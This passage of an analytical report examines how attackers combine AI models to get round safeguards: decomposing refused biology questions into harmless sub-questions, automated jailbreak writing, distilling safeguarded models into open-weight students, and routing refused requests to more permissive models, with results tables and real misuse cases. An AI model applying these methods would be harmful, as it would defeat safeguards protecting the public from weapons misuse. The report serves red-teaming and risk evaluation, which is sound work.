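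The new benchmark therefore has three criteria. Weak models must do no better on the questions than random guessing, safeguarded models must refuse them, and a strong model that is willing to answer must be able to. The researchers applied these criteria as a series of filters:

- GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into harder and more dangerous ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
- DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 each answered them. The researchers kept the 4,042 questions on which all three agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct.
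- They then kept the 1,227 questions that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused.
- Finally, they kept questions that two weaker open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five. Fifty biology questions were left, about 1% of the candidates.

An appendix describes 7,500 candidates in three rounds, while the main text gives 4,800, but both accounts end with the same fifty questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions. The uplift on these was smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them.

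The fifty questions do seem to measure knowledge of biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

### What decomposition added

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B split each question into sub-questions for a safeguarded model and then chose the final answer. The researchers compared this decomposition attack with four kinds of jailbreak. They also tested an improved version, in which Qwen had extra training in writing sub-questions and asked more of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

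| Safeguarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

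The original form of decomposition beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. The improved form also won clearly on o3 and narrowly on GPT-4o. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and slightly better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Brown and colleagues' table shows a jailbreak ahead by 0.7 points, effectively a tie, though they count the model as another success for decomposition.

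Decomposition helps most where direct refusals are most common. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48% of the sub-questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% and 42%, respectively. The higher answer rates explain the gains, but more than half of the supposedly harmless sub-questions still didn't look harmless enough to get an answer.

Both changes in the improved version seem to help. In a separate test with Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. The training used 700 examples in which OpenAI's o3-mini had split up harmless general-knowledge questions. Without a strong model to consult, the trained Qwen did no better than the original, so the training had improved its sub-questions and not its knowledge of biology. Strictly speaking, the improved attack combines three models, since Qwen learned to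 split up questions from o3-mini's examples.

On WMDP questions, which the strong model answers willingly, decomposition did worse than asking directly. The researchers conclude that decomposition doesn't work simply by spending more computation on a question. Splitting a question makes the answer worse, so the attacker gains overall only when the strong model would refuse the original question.

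### How large is the gain?

The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, and with four options, blind guessing would score 25%. GPT-5's 18.7% under the best jailbreak is *below* that, because a refusal earns no marks. A real attacker would guess, or ask Qwen, whenever GPT-5 refused. If every miss was a refusal, guessing would raise the jailbreak's score to

$$18.7 + \frac{81.3}{4} \approx 39\%$$

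The true figure is probably lower, since some of the misses must have been wrong answers. But decomposition has this fallback built in, because Qwen produces the final answer even if GPT-5 refuses. So some of the 27-point gap between the two methods comes from the scoring.

Guessing also inflates the decomposition score. If the pair knew the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.453$, which gives $k \approx 0.27$.

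The researchers also ran Qwen2.5-7B in every role, a check that mattered a great deal in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it wrote the sub-questions, answered them and chose the final answer. GPT-5 added about 12 points to the best of those scores in the original attack and 17 in the improved one. These gains are real, but much smaller than the 44-point jump from 1.3% to 45.3%.

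All these scores are quite uncertain. The reported errors are mostly two or three points and seem to reflect variation between repeated runs. The small sample of fifty questions adds more uncertainty. If each question nearly always gave the same result across runs, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about seven points.

### The effect of choosing the questions

Qwen2.5-7B was bound to do badly on this benchmark, because the researchers had discarded the questions it could answer. The last filter kept only the questions that both weaker models got wrong in at least four runs out of five, which was about 4% of the questions that reached it. If the models had been guessing among four options, each would have got that many runs wrong on 63% of the questions, and the filter would have kept about 40%. So an attacker with small open-weight models could already answer many of the questions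 that Claude refused, or could at least spot the right option among the wrong ones.

This is acceptable in a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, which needs questions where an attack can make a difference. But we can't infer from the uplift on these fifty questions how much GPT-5 would add across dangerous biology questions in general. It would probably add much less, since a weak model can often answer without help.

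The filter for answerable questions causes a more serious problem because it required DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, both open-weight models, to agree on every answer. An attacker who downloads them has two of the three models that produced the answer key, and may not need a safeguarded model.

The researchers partly anticipate this objection. They say that evaluators often have strong unrestricted models that attackers lack, and can use them to write and check questions while measuring uplift with more widely available models. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but two of the models that checked the answers in this case were available for download.

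An appendix reports results for an attacker with a better open-weight model, using six sub-questions per question and none of the extra training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the score for Kimi K2 alone is calculated from the reported uplift.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
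| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 68%, well above the 45% to 51% that the smaller Qwen reached with GPT-5's help. GPT-5 added about 20 points to the smaller Qwen, which was close to guessing on its own, 10 points to Qwen2.5-72B and none to Qwen3-235B. The last two figures have standard errors of five or six points, but it is clear enough that GPT-5's uplift on the same fifty questions depends mainly on how strong the attacker's own model is.

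The large gains for Llama and Kimi are less informative. The researchers say both models scored lower on their own because they refused some questions. A determined attacker would remove those refusals first, and much of the apparent uplift might then disappear.

The measures can diverge widely on real data. Gemini 2.5 raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20 points, to 88%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 88.7% under a jailbreak, so the combination uplift was about zero. A developer who looked only at the 20-point gain would worry about the combination, but the jailbreak was the more urgent problem.

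Brown and colleagues give three reasons why their method would still be useful if open-weight models were as capable as safeguarded ones. The first is that a weak unrestricted model can stand in for a human novice. That is plausible, and using a model is much cheaper than running a study with people. But a novice can also download Qwen2.5-72B, so the fair baseline is a novice with the best open-weight model they can run.

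Another argument is that a developer's service may offer more than the model itself. An attacker who runs a model on an ordinary processor might get one token a second, while the developer's hardware produces a hundred from the same model. The service may also include tools or private data. This argument applies well to long tasks where speed matters, but it has little bearing on multiple-choice questions.

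Finally, a model that is weaker overall may be better at one part of a task. For example, an unrestricted model with far more knowledge might still gain from a safeguarded one that reasons more consistently. The results for Qwen2.5-72B give this some support, since it gained from GPT-5 even though it already did well alone. It is unclear from this benchmark whether that would hold for longer tasks.

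### Judging a release by what it adds

Marginal contribution applies a broader and more disputed idea, *marginal risk*, to sets of models. Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of a release as how much it increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk in open-weight models. This raises the question of whether a developer should be allowed to release a model because it adds little to what attackers can already do.

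One argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that a developer can't withdraw other companies' models. If attackers would do just as well without the developer's own model, holding it back protects nobody. Tse and colleagues regard the added risk as minimal when an open-weight model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, adds that a limit fixed at some past date could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

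The main objection is that small additions accumulate, as in the invented series of ten releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal comparisons. The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a developer can make any increase acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies which each add 1% a month together add 10%. It suggests that limiting the *rate* of increase would make more sense, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. A rate limit would stop developers from dividing one large step into several small ones, but the total could still grow indefinitely.

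Marginal contribution can also be zero for every model in a dangerous set. Suppose either of two strong models, together with W, lets attackers complete 50 tasks, and having both adds nothing more. Each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, but if both withdrew, attackers could complete only 10. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. I think the comparison fits models too, because each developer's excuse depends on others doing the same wrong.

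The excuse also gives the least careful company too much influence. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, every later model looks safer by comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also compare their models with those they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because the baseline can shrink after their release, which cannot be reversed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model. Suppose a closed model with poor safeguards already lets attackers complete 50 tasks, and a new open-weight model would let them do the same. The new model's marginal contribution is zero on the day of release. A month later, the closed model's developer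 fixes its safeguards. Attackers could now complete only 10 tasks without the open-weight model, but they still complete 50 with it, so its marginal contribution has risen to 40 tasks. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore exclude from the baseline any model that its owner could withdraw or fix.

### Measuring the baseline

Judging a model by its marginal contribution requires knowing what attackers can do without it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. His example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, it came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well.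 Similar scores on one test don't establish that a new model adds nothing to what is freely available, and Zhang reports that OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

They establish even less about combinations. Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold before a company can weaken its protections to match a rival's without increasing misuse. One is that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues. Two models with the same average score may fail on different tasks, and an attacker with both can use whichever is better for each part. Comparing the models' scores would miss this advantage. The formula for $C(n)$ includes it, but only if the red team runs the new model with the existing ones.

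The other conditions are that attackers know about the rival's riskier model and can easily switch to it. A red team may know which open-weight model is best and have the hardware to run it, while a real attacker uses whatever is well known and convenient. The red team then overestimates $V(A)$ for that attacker and may underestimate what the new model contributes. This matters most for a popular product, which will reach many people who would never have found the alternative.

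Much of the disagreement comes from using "marginal risk" for several comparisons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates it against a world without language models, whereas the definition from Bengio and colleagues includes existing models in the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that developers specify the baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

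A red team can report both comparisons from the same set of tasks by measuring the attacker's success with a fixed set of older tools, with everything now available, and with the new model added. In the invented example, these figures are 10, 40 and 50 if W is the fixed baseline. The developer of N has to justify the increase from 40 to 50. The increase from 10 to 40 happened before N existed, so a report that gave only N's marginal contribution would omit it.

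## What if one model is used to train another?

The combinations described so far leave every model unchanged, but an attacker can also use one model to train another. The attacker asks a safeguarded model harmless questions and trains an unrestricted open-weight model on the answers. If this works, the open-weight model gets better at a harmful task and then does it without the safeguarded model.

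Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*. The teacher model supplies the answers, and the student model learns from them. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

### What a side-by-side test misses

In the threat model from Jones and colleagues, the models never change. A red team that follows it can try every division of labour between a new model $n$ and a weak model $w$ without ever testing $w_n$, which is what $w$ becomes after training on $n$'s answers. Attackers can make $w_n$ as soon as $n$ is available, so the marginal contribution of $n$ should include it:

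$$C(n) = V(A \cup \{n, w_n\}) - V(A)$$

A test that leaves out $w_n$ can underestimate what $n$ contributes but can't overestimate it.

Decomposition also needs continued access to $n$. The developer of $n$ can ban the attacker, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. But even if $n$ is closed, none of these steps affects the student $w_n$, which the attacker runs privately and can share. The misuse is also harder for the developer to detect, because the attacker may ask $n$ the harmless questions months earlier and asks only $w_n$ the harmful ones.

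### An experiment with harmless chemistry

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this on tasks about chemical weapons. They wrote questions in a harmless field close to the harmful one, collected a safeguarded model's answers, and fine-tuned an open-weight model (trained it further) on the questions and answers. In most of the experiments, the safeguarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

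The students were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers started from versions whose refusal training had already been removed, so the students couldn't improve by becoming more willing to answer. They also removed the most hazardous substances from the training material, so a filter better at spotting directly harmful requests would have made no difference.

The test used eight tasks from Anthropic's earlier work on its filters. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 8 by comparing it, part by part, with reference answers. These scores agreed with chemical weapons experts on which of two answers was better in 88% of cases. A second measure counted technical keywords.

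The researchers express the result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. If $m(W)$ is the weak model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score after training and $m(S)$ the strong model's score, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 2.0, the strong model 4.0 and the trained model 2.8. The trained model has gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0 points, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR would be negative if training had lowered the model's score, and above 100% if the trained model had outscored the strong model. Here, $S$ is a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the safeguarded version would refuse the tasks.

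A PGR is a share of a gap that differs between students, so the same gain can give different PGRs. If the weak model in the example had started at 0.0, the same gain of 0.8 points would give a PGR of 20%. The researchers dropped any task on which the strong model did not beat the weak one by at least four standard errors. This avoids dividing by a gap that might be noise, but the average then covers only tasks where the student had something to learn.

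### What the student learned

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, recovered 24.7%. The larger model may not have gained more points, because the smaller one probably started further behind. Keyword counts gave higher figures, including 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Two controls tested whether the teacher was responsible. In one, the weak student model wrote the questions and answers itself and then trained on them. This control serves the same purpose as giving one model every role in a decomposition experiment. In the other, the student trained on chemistry textbooks. Both controls used roughly as much text as the main experiment and produced small gains or none across all four students.

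The table shows the average PGR for Llama 3.3 70B under different kinds of training. The researchers did not prepare all the data the same way, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training material | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook passages | −4.6% |
| Textbook passages recast as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Harmless answers from a distant branch of chemistry | 7.4% |
| Harmless answers from the closest branch | 33.7% |
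| Harmless answers, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Harmful answers | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The textbooks in the control ranged from high-school to undergraduate level, so the results show that Claude's outputs are better training data than introductory chemistry textbooks. A more advanced public source might have done better. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that publicly available data is not enough.

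The results by topic suggest that the student learned more than Claude's writing style, which could impress a grader without making the answers more useful. Training on answers about the closest branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, while training on answers about the distant branch, which had a similar length and format, recovered only 7.4%. That difference is more than five standard errors. Training on biology recovered 16.9%, but one of the eight tasks is mainly about a biological agent, which inflates the figure.

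It is less clear what the student did learn. The researchers checked whether 40 answers to each of four tasks, before and after training, had a workable overall method. On one task, the share that did rose from 0% to 11%, which they describe as a worrying sign that harmless data can teach harmful facts. But 11% of 40 is only four or five answers, so the rise could be chance. On another task, the share fell from 23% to 0%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. When the researchers supplied a correct method, the student also tended to use it as well as or better than it had before training, so some of the improvement may be in general chemical skill.

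Fine-tuning also did better than putting Claude's answers in the student's prompt. Given up to 50 harmless questions and answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and adding more examples did not reliably help. This is the most direct evidence that a side-by-side test can miss gains from fine-tuning, but it isn't conclusive. The examples were general, whereas an attacker who uses decomposition asks the strong model questions chosen for the task, and the study did not compare fine-tuning with decomposition.

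### What the safeguards prevented

Training the student on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers. The researchers conclude that safeguards keep harmful answers out of the training data and so reduce the student's gain by about a third.

That is a narrow measure of what safeguards do. Without safeguards, Claude would do the task when asked, so the attacker would have no reason to train a student and would close 100% of the gap by definition. Compared with that, the safeguards kept the attacker from closing about two thirds of the gap. An attacker who can jailbreak the teacher will usually do better by asking it directly, so training a student makes most sense when the teacher is hard to jailbreak. The method also worked against a Claude system guarded by filters that had largely withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

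The protection weakens as teachers improve. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1% of the gap, more than harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two experiments prepared their data differently, but this changed the result by only about five points when the teacher was the same. In both the Anthropic and the OpenAI families, each new release taught Llama more than the one before. Llama's published weights were the same throughout, so a developer who had tested them before release with the best teacher then available would have underestimated how much later teachers could improve the model.

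The 71.1% is still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Opus is better at these tasks, Llama recovered less of the gap to Opus itself. On one task, Llama scored far enough above Sonnet to reach a PGR of about 180%. A fixed reference suits a tester who needs to know whether the student reaches a particular level of danger, rather than how far ahead the teacher is.

These figures come from scoring written answers that nobody tried to carry out, so they aren't success rates. The researchers point out that one small mistake can ruin a whole procedure, so a student might recover 39% of the gap and still complete no more tasks than before. For the same reason, a PGR can't substitute for $V$ in the formula for marginal contribution.

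Eight tasks is also a very small sample. The reported errors reflect how much the answers to those tasks varied, and another eight tasks might have given quite different averages. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method works in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. The main results also come from a teacher and students released in 2024. Stronger students may have less to learn, as with the biology questions on which GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3-235B, but they may also learn more from each answer.

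### Distillation on an industrial scale

Companies now use the same basic technique on a far larger scale to copy general abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. The main training set in the chemistry experiment had 9.7 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth as many.

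In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

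Anthropic's own, more detailed account from the same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Exchange counts overstate the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

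Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The agencies' evidence is hard for outsiders to assess, and some of it is puzzling. They list GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they date R1 to early 2025. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s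 Kimi K3*.

There are also technical reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of it. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at tasks, and that another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues similarly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and the large gains come later. Lambert considered DeepSeek's use negligible in response to the February figures, which credited it with only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million in two weeks of July, so that view is out of date, but his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the count.

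Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a developer approach the broad abilities of leading models with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It expects much larger savings for a developer who wants only a narrow ability. This matters for misuse because an attacker may need a model that is good at only one thing.

### Does general skill carry over to harmful tasks?

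Most of the exchanges in these campaigns were about coding, reasoning and using software tools. If Chinese models became better at programming by learning from Claude, that would not show that they became better at helping with weapons. The chemistry experiment measured a gain in a harmful field, but the gain came from a small set of answers chosen for their closeness to that field.

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. This is plausible, since models' scores on the fifty hard biology questions that Brown and colleagues selected closely followed their general ability in biology. But Anthropic's account includes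 no figures or description of the experiments, and the company has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

The chemistry results seem to suggest the opposite, since the gain shrank quickly as the training topic moved away from the target. The two findings may be compatible. A few thousand answers on a distant topic may teach a student little it can use elsewhere, while millions of exchanges that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning could improve its reasoning in general. Nobody has published a test of whether the larger kind of training improves a student's performance on harmful tasks, with refusals removed from the student both before and after training.

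Anthropic also warns that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* raises the same concern about distilled models in Chinese military and public-security work. For open-weight models, any skill the student gains matters more than the lost safeguards, which attackers could remove anyway.

One of the campaigns did target a dangerous skill directly. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected other models' solutions. They first tried Claude Fable, but its cybersecurity safeguards made the attempt so unproductive that they gave up. They then switched to another American developer's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they judged both models' safeguards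 to be weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu could still use another model as a teacher. When several teachers are available, testing the best-protected one tells a developer little about what the student model will learn.

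## Which companion models should the test include?

No red team can test a new model with every combination of models an attacker might have. Ten possible companions form 1,023 different sets ($2^{10} - 1$), and there are far more than ten models to choose from. The best way to start a shorter list is to look at what attackers already do, which AI companies describe in regular reports on the accounts they have banned.

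### What attackers combine

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the use of several models as a growing trend. The clearest case was a Russian influence operation called Stop News. Its operators asked ChatGPT for a video script, cut it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a prompt for each piece, apparently to use in another company's video generator. A Chinese-speaking group that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell which model made the videos, or whether the phishing group went on to use DeepSeek this way.

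OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Another model may have done the planning that ChatGPT refused, or the user may not have needed one, since their original request already set out a six-part plan.

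Anthropic published more detailed cases in September 2026. In one, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were fake. Over two weeks in April, Claude sent about 2.4 million messages posing as about 4,700 invented people. The studio also paid real people to appear on the apps, and a small model from another company suggested replies for them. A third model, an image editor, made the profile pictures.

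Another case involved a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of the researchers were virologists, and one project could have made a virus more dangerous. The platform's developer built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the developer returned within days and then routed sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The developer also had an automated check that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals, and also helped edit the project's written output. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm.

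Some attackers use one model to build a system that runs on another. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform uses models on the service's own premises, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with development but didn't affect the platform. A Chinese defence researcher connected a self-hosted model to military targeting software that Claude had helped write.

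Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) noted in November that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Such agents can all run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's cases, a weapons group in Yemen had one copy of Claude write guidance software, another do research and a third review the code. Under the threat model from Jones and colleagues, that is still a single-model attack.

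### Evidence of pairing, not of uplift

These cases show that attackers use models together, but not that they achieved more than they would have with the best single model, because nobody made that comparison. Anthropic discusses uplift, but defines it as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. The dating studio needed a second model for pictures because Claude doesn't generate images. But a single model that handles both text and images might have worked just as well, in which case the combination uplift would have been zero.

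The visible results are mostly unimpressive. Videos on the Stop News operation's YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them further. The videos it found from the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each. These view counts are only weak evidence about the models, since an operation's reach also depends on how many followers its accounts have. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. In a February 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development.

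The reports can't show how common combinations are, either. Each company sees mainly what happens on its own service, and an attacker who runs two open-weight models on private hardware may escape every developer's notice. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new.

The reports are more useful for finding out which models attackers can get hold of:

- **The developer's own older models.** One researcher spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work.
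- **Other companies' closed models.** A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated system into handing over its access keys for several providers at once.
- **Large open-weight models.** Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that hackers linked to China run AI on their victims' computing power, where outsiders have less chance of monitoring it. A red team therefore can't assume that the cost of hardware puts the largest models out of an attacker's reach.

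A red team needs to know which model a product sold to criminals runs on. That model may already be on its list, so the product doesn't necessarily belong there under its own name. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Xantharox, a toolkit that was advertised as custom-made offensive AI but ran on open-source tools and public models such as Gemini. According to Anthropic, another group sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model.

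### Six roles for a companion

It is better to choose companion models by what they could do for the attacker, because a list of model names goes out of date within months. Most of these roles have appeared in the experiments described so far, but writing jailbreaks for the model under test has not. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues had one language model write a prompt, read the target model's reply and revise the prompt. This often succeeded in fewer than twenty attempts. The attacker needs little skill at jailbreaking because the companion supplies it. Unlike decomposition, this attack becomes harder when the target refuses more reliably.

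| Role | What the companion supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted finisher | Willingness to do the harmful part | Llama 2 70B adds security flaws to code written by Claude (Jones and colleagues) |
| Planner | A way to split the task and assemble the results | An unrestricted 14-billion-parameter model writes harmless-looking questions and combines the answers (Liao and colleagues) |
| Stronger adviser | Skill that the model under test lacks | Claude 3 Opus solves related harmless tasks for Mixtral (Jones and colleagues) |
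| Attack writer | Jailbreaks for the model under test | One model revises its prompts until another complies (Chao and colleagues) |
| Student | A private model that keeps some of the skill | Llama 3.3 70B trains on Claude's answers about harmless chemistry (Kaunismaa and colleagues) |
| Specialised tool | An ability that the language model lacks | An image editor makes profile pictures for fake dating profiles (Anthropic) |

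One companion can fill several roles. An unrestricted model that plans the attack will often finish it too, as in Liao and colleagues' experiment. The student is the most expensive companion to include because it is the only one the red team has to train.

### Biological design tools

Biological design models are the specialised tools that cause most concern. They learn from data such as protein sequences and propose new molecules with chosen properties. They don't hold a conversation, and a beginner may struggle to install one, give it a sensible task or interpret the results. A language model could help with these steps, so the pair might let a beginner do something that neither model makes possible alone.

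Two of Anthropic's cases come close to this. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins, then to develop it into a system that generates and optimises new molecules. Another used Claude in projects to redesign toxins by computer. The first had an explicit medical purpose and the second a largely medical one, although the same methods could produce harmful substances. Anthropic's filters allowed most of this work by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and here Claude was helping trained researchers study new compounds. Anthropic doesn't report how well the resulting molecules worked, or what the researchers could have done without Claude.

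Published evaluations of such pairings are scarce. The biology and chemistry tests described so far scored multiple-choice answers or written instructions and plans, so they would miss a gain that comes from operating a design tool. To measure that gain, a red team could set a harmless design task and compare novices who have the tool, the language model or both. It should test specialists separately, because they can already run the tool and the language model may only save them time.

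### When the new model is the weaker partner

A leading model can be the weaker partner in a combination, though its developer will naturally think of it as the stronger one. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, was the weaker partner when Opus advised it on hacking scripts.

This gives two tests. In the first, the new model supplies the skill and a companion does the harmful part. In the second, the new model does the harmful part and a stronger companion supplies the skill. Most models need both tests, because few are either the strongest available or too weak to be useful.

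The second test matters most for an open-weight release, because attackers can remove the model's refusals and ask the best closed models for help with whatever it can't do. A developer who tests the open model alone may find it too weak to be dangerous and publish it, even though a closed model would readily supply the skills it lacks. After the release, attackers could also use each stronger closed model that comes out.

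The second test is also awkward to run because the best adviser models usually belong to competitors. A red team can pay for ordinary access, as an attacker might, but the competitor may detect suspicious requests and ban the account. The test would be easier to run if developers agreed to give each other's red teams access for these tests.

Small closed models also need the second test if their safeguards are weaker than those of the developer's best model. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for this reason. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. But it considered them without a stronger adviser, which might have filled some of the gaps in their knowledge.

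### How good are the available models?

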